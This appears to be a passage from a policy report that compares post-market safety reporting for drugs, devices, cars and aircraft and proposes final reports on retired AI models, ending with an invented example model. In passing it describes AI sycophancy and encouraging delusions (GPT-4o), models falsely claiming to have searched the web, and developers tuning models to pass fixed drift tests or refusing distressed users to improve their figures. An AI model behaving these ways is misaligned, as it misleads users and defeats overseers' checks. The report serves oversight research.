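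| Cars, early-warning data | The end of each quarter | The manufacturer | The US road safety agency | An investigation or recall |
| Cars, automated driving | A crash with the system switched on | The manufacturer or operator | The same agency and the public | The same |
| Aircraft, accident investigation | An accident | An independent government body | Regulators, industry and the public | Safety recommendations |
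| Aircraft, near-miss reports | A worker's decision to report | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | NASA, then anyone, without names | Safety alerts |

### Drugs

Drug companies test a new drug on a limited number of patients, often leaving out the sickest, and doctors watch these patients more closely than they will watch later ones. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) gives these as reasons to keep assessing a drug after approval, since some reactions, such as severe liver injury, may be too rare to appear in a trial. Tests of an AI model before release have much the same limits.

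The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The American drug regulator adopted it as guidance (FDA, 2016). The company counts its reporting periods from the drug's first approval anywhere in the world, so that regulators in different countries can review the same data. Many regions require a report every six months for at least the first two years, then allow longer intervals. Regulators may shorten the interval when they approve a new use, and some can ask for an extra report at any time. The company has 70 days to submit a report that covers six or twelve months, and 90 days to submit one that covers a longer period.

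The company must examine whether new information agrees with what it previously knew about the drug's benefits and risks. A post-deployment safety report would make a similar comparison, and each of the five questions about an AI model has a counterpart in the drug report.

| Question about an AI model | Counterpart in a drug report |
|---|---|
| Versions, services and users | Approved forms, doses and countries; estimated number of patients |
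| How often expected problems occurred | Evaluation of known risks in light of patient exposure |
| Unforeseen events | A list of new, ongoing and closed "signals", meaning possible new risks |
| Changes to safeguards, and why | Actions taken for safety reasons; whether measures to reduce risk worked |
| What the developer does not know | Missing information, with a statement wherever a section has no data |

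The estimate of patient numbers is essential because thirty cases of liver failure would be alarming among ten thousand patients but might be due to chance among ten million. Under the guideline, companies also weigh risks against benefits, which they did much less under its 1996 predecessor. Companies must send urgent news separately, and the report is written for regulators rather than patients.

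A periodic report can only use data that somebody has collected. If the existing data don't answer an important question, the FDA can require the company to run a new study or trial, either at approval or later, when new safety information appears. The FDA also approves some drugs early based on an indirect sign of benefit, and the company must then prove that patients really do better.

### Medical devices

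The European Union requires similar reports for medical devices, with more frequent updates for riskier ones. The Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *Guidance on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR)* (2022) explains the rules. Makers of the riskiest devices, and of many in the next class down, must update their reports at least once a year. Most moderate-risk devices need an update every two years, and the lowest-risk ones need only a simpler report.

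The manufacturer must give its sales volume and estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. It must also say whether the balance of benefit and risk has changed. The main reader is a notified body, a private organisation that certifies devices under government supervision. For implants and the riskiest devices, the notified body must add its own evaluation to the report. Neither type of report is written primarily for the public.

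Under the guidance, a manufacturer that permanently stops selling a device for non-commercial reasons should inform the authorities. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator if safety was part of its reason for withdrawing GPT-4o.

The reports may soon become less frequent. According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, the European Commission has proposed that makers of higher-risk devices update them once in the first year and every two years after that. Manufacturers would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that don't involve death, a serious decline in health or a public health threat. The reform is not yet law, but the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on it on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive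 medicale*. The committee supported simpler rules but insisted that they not lower safety standards.

### Cars

American carmakers send early-warning data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every quarter. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also tell the agency within five working days, notify owners and offer a remedy. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the early-warning data are poorly suited to automated driving. The data do not identify which vehicles have the technology, and a carmaker need not report a death unless someone has claimed that a defect was involved.

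NHTSA therefore issued a special order in 2021, and has amended it three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers two groups of systems: those that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and those that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and one of these things happened:

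- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag inflated
- a vehicle had to be towed away, if the system was one that can do all the driving

Companies file monthly reports on many of the less serious crashes involving the more automated systems. They can't wait to verify a claim before reporting it, because a news story or lawsuit counts as notice. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

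NHTSA intends to publish most of what companies submit, which makes the order much more open than California's rules on AI incidents. But a company may ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the written account of the crash, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the version of the driving system. Without the version, an outsider who sees several similar crashes may not know whether an update caused or fixed the problem. Outsiders face much the same difficulty with GPT-4o.

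The 2025 amendment shows how a regulator can reduce the burden of reporting. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes after finding that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. It also stopped requiring duplicate reports, as well as monthly statements from companies with nothing to report. It expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,300. One drawback is that when a company sends nothing in a month, the agency no longer has written confirmation that the company had nothing to report.

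The order is also limited to crashes. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A car can block an ambulance without touching anything, and its operator would not then have to report the incident under the order. The agency can still investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them another way.

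### Aircraft

Aviation is the only one of the four industries where someone other than the company normally writes the main account. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and could itself have made mistakes. The manufacturer and airline supply technical staff but do not decide the conclusions, and the Board bars lawyers and insurers from taking part.

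The Board publishes its findings and recommends changes. It can't order anyone to make them, but the Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses one. In Bovens's terms, the Board obtains and judges the account, and others impose the consequences.

American law also bars the Board's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. The rule covers the Board's analysis and conclusions, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. It doesn't cover an airline's internal review, and in other fields courts disagree about whether a jury may see a company's investigation of its own accident. A similar rule for AI would therefore not protect a retrospective that a developer wrote about its own model.

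Aircraft accidents are too rare to be the only source of lessons. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA generally won't fine a person or suspend their licence for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days, it involved no crime or accident, and they have had no recent violations.

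NASA keeps the identities of people who report confidential but makes the lessons public. It has less reason to hide what pilots tell it because it is not their regulator or employer. California's arrangement for AI incidents is nearly the reverse, since the contents of reports stay confidential. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests can conflict with public safety when governments promise companies full confidentiality.

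### After the product leaves the market

Physical products usually remain in use after sales end, so the makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft have duties tied to how long their products are used. The European rules for medical devices are the clearest. If a hospital can store an implant for up to three years and the implant is designed to last ten years in the body, the manufacturer must keep updating its safety report for 13 years after selling the last one, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group. The report must cover at least complaints, serious incidents, corrective actions, trends and relevant research. The duty ends no later than ten years after the last sale for most devices and 15 years for implants, even if the product is designed to last longer.

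Early-warning data on ordinary cars cover the current model year and the nine before it, so a discontinued model stays in the data for about a decade. Owners can generally get free recall repairs for up to 15 years after the car was first sold. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million older cars because a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The company had already stopped making several of the models, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion.

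In aviation, a manufacturer must report serious defects for as long as it holds the design's certificate, even if production has ended. Investigators also examine accidents involving aircraft that are no longer made. When a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, about twenty years after production ended, French investigators published a full report. But when an airline retires an aircraft without an accident, no one has to publish a report on its service.

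Drugs are probably the best comparison, because patients usually stop taking a drug soon after it leaves the market. In the United States, the duty to report is tied to the approval, so a company that stops selling a drug must keep reporting until the FDA withdraws the approval, which it often does at the company's request. European regulators encourage a company whose authorisation has ended to keep collecting reports, in case some reactions appear late, but generally don't require this.

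Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A few months later, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They based the estimate on the records of about 1.4 million patients of a Californian health provider. It came too late to protect anyone from Vioxx, but it showed how much harm regulators had missed at a time when similar drugs were still on sale.

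A hosted AI model is more like Vioxx than an implant, because nobody can use it once the last service retires it. There is therefore less reason to require 13 years of regular reports. The case for one final assessment is stronger, because some harms come to light late and the developer's next model may repeat them. A model with downloadable weights is more like an implant, since people can keep using it for years after the developer has lost interest.

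### How well the systems work

Regulators have had trouble getting companies to finish required studies. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Steven Woloshin and colleagues tracked 614 studies that companies agreed or were ordered in 2009 and 2010 to carry out. More than five years later, about a fifth had not started and only a little over half were complete.

Delays in follow-up studies matter because the drug is usually on sale in the meantime. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker run a trial to confirm the benefit. Results in 2019 showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Few AI models remain on sale for even two years, so a study this slow would usually come too late to affect the model it examined.

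Voluntary reports of side effects miss most cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions reported with an estimate of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. Even in studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85%. The unreported share varies from drug to drug, so a regulator cannot correct for it with a single adjustment.

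Collecting data does not ensure that anyone will act on it. Some General Motors staff knew about the faulty ignition switch for about a decade before the recall, and the company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints and early-warning data about the cars, and in 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised weaknesses in how the agency collected and analysed such information. Even when an agency orders a recall, some owners do not bring their cars in. NHTSA scheduled a workshop in November 2026 partly to discuss how to raise completion rates, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

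Aviation has the best reputation for follow-up reporting. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One likely reason is that the boards' recommendations help only if airlines and regulators have the means to carry them out. Stein and colleagues also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

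Publishing results can make things worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication began.

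The "report cards" matched patients and hospitals better, which was one of their aims. But the published rates did not fully account for how ill patients had been, so surgeons could improve their figures by avoiding the sickest. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients, who had less to gain from an operation. Spending rose and health outcomes worsened overall, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the policy had done harm, at least in the short run.

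The study is strong evidence that publishing a badly adjusted rate can distort behaviour. It is weaker evidence against publishing safety records generally, because surgeons can turn away patients more easily than most manufacturers can choose their customers. Chatbot developers are more like surgeons, because they can also turn people away. A developer judged on how often its model mishandled suicidal users could make the model refuse to talk to anyone who seemed distressed, which would improve the rate even if those people were worse off.

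### How far the comparison holds for AI models

AI models stay in use for a much shorter time than most drugs or devices, which affects how often developers would need to report. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it from its own API exactly a year later. Under the annual schedule for high-risk devices, the first reporting period would have ended on the day of retirement. Under the six-monthly schedule for new drugs, Anthropic would have submitted one report while the model was still in its API and a second by 14 October 2026. AWS sells the model until 8 January 2027, so a third report would cover the last months of sales. Periodic reports are still possible for models with such short periods of use, but the last report matters more because only one or two may come before it.

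AI models can also change while keeping the same name. A pill approved in 2020 normally has the same active ingredient in 2026, whereas OpenAI updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times within a year. Regulators of other products have begun to allow for planned changes. Under the European device proposal, a manufacturer could agree with its notified body on changes it may make without giving notice each time, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. When NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy cars that don't meet some existing standards, it kept the power to issue permissions that can expand as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). These arrangements cover permission to change a product but don't address how to record which version was in use when something went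 wrong.

A general-purpose model is harder to assess than a drug because it has no fixed purpose. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and its maker weighs the benefits and risks for each. The maker's report also considers risks from unapproved uses, but it starts from the approved ones. There is no obvious way to weigh the help GPT-4o gave millions of people with their homework against the harm it may have done to a few people in crisis. A developer could still compare each risk named in its system card with what happened and describe the main benefits separately, even if an overall verdict on whether benefits outweigh risks is harder to reach.

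Successive AI models may also share training data, methods and safeguards, much as different cars share parts. American recalls of Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal fragments, covered about 67 million inflators in cars from many manufacturers, and regulators had to trace the part through dozens of car models. When OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several AI models during training, it likewise named all the models affected. A report on a retired model would be more useful if it stated which components behind a problem were still in use.

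This overlap is a reason to group related models, but grouping can hide older ones. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register of advanced models that developers would review twice a year. To reduce paperwork, a developer could group models into families and keep details up to date for only the most capable model on each main measure. That may suit a regulator who wants to know what AI can do now, but developers would probably stop updating a retired model's details as soon as its successor outperformed it. European device makers can also cover several products in one report, but they must justify the grouping and show how each product performs.

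AI developers' biggest advantage in follow-up reporting is their logs. A drug company usually learns of a reaction only if a patient or doctor reports it, and it has to estimate from sales how many people took the drug. An AI developer may have records of millions of conversations, including those nobody complained about. It can count both failures and uses, so the under-reporting that weakens drug safety data need not affect the failure rates it calculates. Carmakers have had to build data recorders into their cars to collect similar records. Haling (2026), in *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols*, reports that new American rules will expand what these recorders store from the moments before a crash, phased in from September 2028.

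Graham and his colleagues could link prescriptions to later heart attacks because one health provider held records of both. A chatbot's developer usually can't link its logs to records of what later happened to users. With those logs, it could give a better account than a drug company of how often its product misbehaved, but a much worse one of how many people it hurt.

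## Arguments for and against mandatory reporting

None of the main proposals for monitoring AI models in use would require a developer to report on each model it retires. Most concern models still on sale, and many of the arguments for and against a duty to report on retired models are therefore inferences from what people have said about reporting in general.

### What a duty could achieve

A developer releases a model partly because it predicts that the model will behave acceptably, and a final report would show whether that prediction was right. Ziosi and colleagues list encouraging thorough monitoring as an open problem while the practice remains "largely voluntary, fragmented, and weakly standardised". A company that can choose when to compare its predictions with what happened can also publish only the favourable comparisons. Williams and colleagues made their forecast for GPT-5.4 without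 seeing the outcomes, but they analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. A legal duty could require every developer to record its predictions before release and report on all of them afterwards.

A reporting duty could also reveal slow or widespread harms that never become a reportable incident, such as those that sycophancy, over-reliance on AI and failures of safeguards can cause. Stein and colleagues want researchers to have anonymised chat logs to study these problems. Partnership on AI gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. If policymakers knew what share of prompts produced such images, they could write rules in proportion to the problem.

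Mandatory reporting would give regulators and injured people a common record. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most publicly acknowledge none. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a silent company manages its risks well or not at all. Companies that disclose gain little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. The study covers corporate risk statements, not individual models, but the first developer to publish a frank retrospective on a retired model would probably face the same problem. Its retrospective would stand out less if all its competitors had to publish one too.

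An old model's safety record could help a developer judge its successor. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies already publish safety comparisons between versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, gives changes in refusals and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro. These comparisons use test results. If a developer also knew how often the older model had failed in use, it could check whether the last improvement in test scores had meant better behaviour. This check matters most when the two models share training data or safeguards.

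Finally, a duty to report would prevent a company from ending scrutiny of a model's safety by withdrawing the model. No source consulted makes this argument directly, but it could draw on OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit over Wan Bowen's death, in which the company said the version involved was no longer available. Some evidence suggests that making failures public changes later products. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them.

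### Objections that could defeat any duty

Three objections, if correct, would count against any form of mandatory reporting: the benefit is too small once a model is retired, incident reports and audits are enough, and companies would respond by measuring less.

A natural objection to requiring safety reports on retired models is that they come too late to matter, though this is an inference, since no published version of the objection turned up. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives three goals for reporting: making people aware of risks, encouraging developers to adopt better safety practices, and enabling governments to respond. A report on a retired model does little for an urgent government response. It can still serve the other two goals, because the developer usually has a newer model on sale and other companies use similar methods. Some customers may also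 still be using the "retired" model through another service. The objection is much stronger for a model that few people used and whose methods the developer has abandoned, and a report of a few lines would probably be enough in that case.

People who prefer to rely on incident reports can argue that collecting too much information is a danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends starting with a narrow definition of a harmful event, because too many reports could hide the important ones. It also mentions reporting fatigue. This is sensible advice for an incident system, but it strengthens the case for a separate report on each model, because a narrower definition leaves out more ordinary harm. A single document could count minor failures without sending an office thousands of notices.

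Audits alone don't replace missing safety reports, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its procedures may never calculate how often a model misled its users. The law could require auditors to calculate this, but that would be a form of mandatory reporting.

The objection about measurement is the most serious of the three. Polinsky and Shavell showed that companies have less reason to study a risk if they must publish whatever they find, and Stein and colleagues warn that companies may look less hard for misuse if they have to report it. But companies also have reasons to avoid knowledge when they have no duty to report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, unless the law requires documentation, developers tend to suppress records of danger to avoid accountability. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, in which a jury punished Ford over the Pinto's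 fuel tank after seeing the company's internal documents. Verdicts like this may lead lawyers to advise engineers to write less down.

Both arguments can be right. The objection defeats a duty only to publish results, but not a duty to take certain measurements as well. Regulators would need to update the list of required measurements as complaints revealed other harms.

Legal protection could make developers more willing to investigate. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it reports risks early. However, injured people might then be unable to use the record that the reporting duty was supposed to give them. A compromise would keep a developer's explanations and recommendations out of court but let plaintiffs use its counts and dates. American law already treats official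 investigations of aircraft accidents roughly this way.

### Objections about the design

The remaining objections are reasons to write the duty carefully. One is that companies' figures would not be comparable. If one developer counted users and another counted messages, a ranking of their models would be worthless. Partnership on AI found no agreement on basic matters such as what makes an incident "serious", and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly when used to compare different kinds of risk.

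The most useful comparison is between a developer's predictions and its own results, which only requires the developer to use the same definition for both. Standards for comparing companies could come later, and Partnership on AI expects early attempts at documentation to help shape them. Until then, regulators should discourage rankings, especially since rankings based on badly adjusted rates can push companies to avoid the users who most need help.

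Stein and colleagues raise concerns about privacy and misuse, which mainly affect how much detail a developer should publish. The developer could merge very small groups of users to protect privacy, and give the technical details of a failed safeguard only to a regulator to limit misuse.

Cost is a good argument against covering every model. McKernon and colleagues warn that reporting rules could overburden start-ups and that overly frequent or detailed updates could slow innovation. A large developer can spread the cost of a measurement team over hundreds of millions of users, but a company with 50,000 users can't. If both had to grade millions of conversations for each model, the rule would favour the larger company and might protect very few people. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem.

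The last objection is that a developer could write a reassuring report that says little. It might choose an easy measure, describe its safeguards at length and mention only in passing that it had excluded half its traffic. Stein and colleagues cite a study of drug safety research as evidence that industry-funded monitoring can be poor when companies lack the right incentives. A duty that let developers choose the report's contents might be worse than no duty, because a company could claim that it had met its legal obligations. Fixed questions would help, as would a separate source of evidence, such as the public reporting system that Dai and colleagues propose. If hundreds of users had complained about a problem that the report did not mention, a regulator would know to ask about it.

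### When developers should report

The timing of a report determines whom it can help. GPT-4o shows the differences, using the six-month interval that regulators apply to new drugs.

| Timing | What OpenAI would have had to write | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At retirement | One report after the model left ChatGPT in February 2026, with an update after it leaves the API in January 2027 | Too late for ChatGPT's users |
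| Every six months | Reports on the periods ending in November 2024, May and November 2025, and May and November 2026, then a short final one | More work, some of it repetitive |
| On a trigger | A report on the April 2025 update, if it crossed the threshold | Could miss harm that builds up without any change to the model |

If AI companies had the same 70 days to report as drug companies, OpenAI's report on the period that included the April 2025 update would have been due in late July 2025. Shortly after that date, the company admitted that GPT-4o had failed to recognise some signs of delusion and dependency. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT more than six months after the report would have been due.

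*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers a similar choice for models that companies use only internally. It favors regular standalone reports over a section in the next model's system card, because uses unrelated to a new release might otherwise go unreported. The argument applies at least as well to models sold to the public, since their problems can also arise between releases.

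Regular reports would be most useful for widely used models that stay on sale for more than a year. For shorter-lived models, one report at retirement might be enough if the developer also had to report major changes promptly. The law would have to define retirement as the date the developer removes the model from its own main service. Otherwise, a private contract with a single customer could delay the report for years.

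### Reporting changes before retirement

Abraham and Bucknall make the most detailed proposal for trigger-based reporting. They want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three tests of what has changed in a model or the system around it.

| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model scores very differently on a set of standard tests, refuses many more or fewer dangerous requests, or gains a dangerous ability it lacked before | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
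| Drift | Its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update its documentation |
| Component | The company changes the standing instructions, filters, search system, available tools or computing time per answer | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger applies even if the model's weights stay the same. It also covers routing, which is how a service decides which model answers a request. The drift trigger might have caught the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, if the fixed prompts had included requests for opinions on users' own bad ideas.

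The numerical thresholds in the proposal are illustrative, and choosing real ones would be difficult. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might tune a model to behave consistently on the fixed prompts while its behavior changed on others. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, though neither would remove the problem. The component trigger could also create a lot of paperwork. A company that adjusted its standing instructions weekly would have to log about fifty changes a year, most of them trivial, so a public log might need to separate safety changes from the rest.

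The proposal would give outsiders a dated history of changes, which is essential for a good final report, but not the number of people each change affected. Its three reporting triggers don't include a model's retirement. Adding it would be simple, since nobody would have to argue about whether it had happened.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose a safe harbour for people who test models, which is different from protecting developers that report on themselves. It would let outsiders run tests in good faith for research, auditing or public policy, even if a company's terms restrict benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. Abraham and Bucknall point to similar protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also specifies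 that the safe harbours it discusses are for outside researchers, not AI companies.

This protection would be especially useful in the weeks before a retirement, when researchers have their last chance to save a model's answers. Limiting it to non-commercial work would exclude some of the people best equipped to do that work, including rival developers. But the protection would still cover universities and charities, which are probably the most credible source of evidence for checking a developer's final report.

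### Who should read and check the report

The public needs less detail than a regulator. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop supported sharing general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies, with access depending on legal role or security clearance. For a retired model, this would mean a short public report with the main rates and gaps, and a confidential annex with the test prompts, the methods attackers used and any figures that would help competitors.

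Developers could write more frankly in a fully confidential report, but customers, journalists and most injured people would never see it. If the whole report were public, developers would have a reason to leave out anything delicate. With a public report and a confidential annex, a developer could move embarrassing facts into the annex by calling them sensitive, so a regulator would need the power to publish them anyway.

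Independent audits would make the reports more credible if the auditors were really independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many supposedly external assessments the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication of bad results. They list several proposed remedies:

- paying for audits from a public or shared fund
- having a regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies
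- making auditors declare conflicts of interest
- giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings

Auditors also need enough access. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests based only on a model's answers are not enough for a rigorous safety assessment. To check a final report, an auditor would mostly need the sampled conversations, the tool that graded them and the records of which version was in use. Few organisations can do this work, so thoroughly auditing every retired model may be impossible for now. A regulator could instead choose which reports to audit after developers had submitted them, so developers would have to prepare every report knowing it might be checked.

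### Which models to cover

McKernon and colleagues suggest deciding whether a model belongs in a government register based on its size, the computing power used to train it and the amount of training data, with special treatment for models built for dangerous fields. These measures give a reasonable idea of what a model can do, but they are a poor guide to how much harm it has already done, because a small, cheap model with 100 million users may have misled more people than an advanced model with a thousand customers.

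A threshold based on the number of users would suit final reports better. Stein and colleagues note that the European Union's Digital Services Act already uses one, placing extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. A law on final reports could apply to models that meet either threshold, so that it covered both the most capable models and the most popular. Developers below both thresholds could file a short form with basic facts about a model's use.

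The law would also need to define what counts as one model. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek used the same name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Ten separate reports would be tedious to write and read, but a single average could hide one bad version. One report with a row for each version would avoid both problems.

### What other proposals would add

Several broader proposals would supply parts of a final report, although none would produce the whole.

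Stein and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize incident reports that link harm to the use of AI, set up ways of obtaining information from companies, begin by requesting a few specific figures while they build up expert staff, and support technical tools such as watermarks and identifiers for AI agents. They prefer a gradual approach because it is hard to know in advance which reporting system will work.

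Voluntary reporting is flexible, but it depends on goodwill, and the companies that cooperate may not be typical. A legal duty to report covers every company, but it works well only if officials know enough to ask precise questions. One suggested model is Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office compel businesses to answer surveys. A similar power over AI developers would let officials require answers about a retired model without waiting for a new law.

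The register proposed by McKernon and colleagues would give each advanced model, or family of models, an official entry before release. The entry would include the developer's test results, describe the model's functions and security, and summarize the techniques used to monitor it after release. Officials could also use the register to link incident reports to the right model. The register would not require licences or set safety standards, and most of the information would stay confidential.

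Under the proposal, developers would describe how they monitored a model but not what they found, which is the main gap for a retrospective. Adding a final entry with the results would be a small change, but enforcement would be harder once the model is retired. A developer that failed to register a model could be fined a percentage of its turnover, and business customers would have to check that any model they used was registered. After the model leaves the market, there would be no pressure from customers, and only the fine would remain.

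Partnership on AI recommends four practices for companies to share information about their models' effects: sharing data on use, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and rule violations, and sharing users' feedback. In November 2024 it reviewed twelve developers and found that almost all progress was in areas that also helped their businesses. For example, most had a way for users to send feedback, and some monitored for incidents. But few published summaries of what they found, and none systematically reported incidents to an outside body.

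Since then, laws in Europe and California have made some incident reports compulsory. Partnership on AI also urged governments to build systems by March 2027 for monitoring how people use the most capable or risky models, but the laws now in force do much less about that. It described a habit of "finger-pointing", in which developers, hosts and application makers each see documentation as someone else's job. A law that made the developer responsible for the final report and required hosts to supply their figures would address this fairly directly.

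### Keeping the evidence

Requiring developers to report when they retire a model would achieve little if they could delete the evidence beforehand. None of the proposals above sets out a full duty to keep conversation logs or weights, so the details that follow are inferences from what a final report would need.

The developer would have to start saving records on the day of release, but it could keep a random sample instead of every conversation. If it saved 10,000 anonymised conversations a day, each marked with the model version, it would have 3.65 million after a year. A behaviour that occurred once in every 100,000 conversations would appear about 36 times in that sample, enough to estimate its rate to within about a third either way.

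Keeping even a sample of conversations would put privacy at risk, because people reveal who they are in what they write as well as in their account details. European data protection law also limits how long a company may keep personal data. A duty to keep conversations would therefore need a fixed end date, strict limits on access and an exemption for customers whose contracts forbid storage.

Storing a retired model's weights costs far less than keeping the model available to the public, and Anthropic has already promised to store them. But the weights alone would not reproduce the product that people used. The developer would also need to keep the standing instructions, filters and tools around the model, and the software that graded its answers. Ten years would be a reasonable starting point for the storage period, matching how long signatories of the European code must keep their main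 safety documents. For an unusually dangerous model, the risk of theft might justify offline storage or a shorter period.

### A one-page report on an invented model

Suppose a company called Norwick retires a chatbot model, Alder 3, after a year. Norwick used Version A for the first six months and Version B for the rest. Before releasing each version, it predicted how often the model would misbehave. The table gives the rates per 100,000 conversations, with the likely range of each in brackets.

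| Behaviour | Version A, predicted | Version A, observed | Version B, predicted | Version B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have searched the web | 20 | 20 (18 to 22) | 20 | 15 (13 to 17) |
| Encouraging a delusion | 2.5 | 3 (2.1 to 3.9) | 3 | 9 (7.5 to 10.5) |
| Giving unsafe advice about stopping a medicine | No prediction | 1 (0.5 to 1.5) | No prediction | 2 (1.3 to 2.7) |
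| Giving serious help with a cyberattack | Below 0.1 | None found; below 0.19 | Below 0.1 | None found; below 0.19 |

The rest of the page would cover the matters below.

| Subject | Norwick's entry |
|---|---|
| Services | Norwick's chat app and API for twelve months; one cloud company will sell Version B for four more months |
| Use | 2 billion conversations with Version A and 3 billion with Version B |
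| Share examined | Norwick could sample from 60% of each version's conversations and graded 2 million per version |
| Uncertainty | The grading software finds about 80% of real cases; staff checked every case it flagged; the ranges allow for chance and for error in the 80% estimate |
| Unforeseen problem | Complaints in month 9 revealed the unsafe advice about medicines; Norwick then searched its saved samples for it |
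| Changes to safeguards | From month 10, conversations with signs of delusion went to a more cautious model; the rate fell from 12 in months 7 to 9 to 6 in months 10 to 12 |
| Successor | Alder 4 uses the same data from users' ratings and the same safeguard |
| Gaps | No data from users who opted out, customers who forbid storage or the cloud company; no information on what happened to users; grading software tested only in English |

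The figure for delusions in Version B comes from 144 cases that staff confirmed among 2 million conversations. Because the software finds only 80% of cases, Norwick divides 144 by 0.8 and estimates that there were 180, or 9 per 100,000. At that rate, the 1.8 billion Version B conversations it could sample from would include about 162,000 cases.

Norwick found no cases of cyberattacks in 2 million conversations. With a sample of that size and software that misses a fifth of cases, it can rule out only rates above about 0.19 per 100,000. It had predicted a rate below 0.1 per 100,000, so the sample was too small to test the prediction.

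A regulator's most important question would be why Version B encouraged delusions three times as often as Norwick predicted. Williams and colleagues describe a way to find out, but it works only if the developer has kept the weights and a sample of conversations. Norwick made its forecast by having Version B answer messages from conversations with Version A. Norwick could now use the same test software to have Version B answer messages from conversations with Version B.

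If the rate came out near 9, the test software would be reproducing real behaviour fairly well, and the forecast probably failed because people's conversations with Version B had developed differently. If the rate stayed near 3, the more likely cause would be something missing from the test setup, such as the product's standing instructions or tools. Norwick would need to fix a different part of its testing in each case before it could trust its forecast for Alder 4.

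The regulator could then ask Norwick:

1. When did staff first notice the rise in delusions, and why did the new safeguard arrive only in month 10?
2. How often does Alder 4 encourage delusions, with and without that safeguard?
3. Has Norwick told the cloud company about the unsafe medical advice, and does the company use the same safeguard?
4. Can Norwick contact users who received that advice, or at least survey a sample of them?
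5. Can it examine a larger sample of conversations about computer security, where cyberattacks are more likely to appear?
6. What can it find out about the 40% of conversations that it did not examine?

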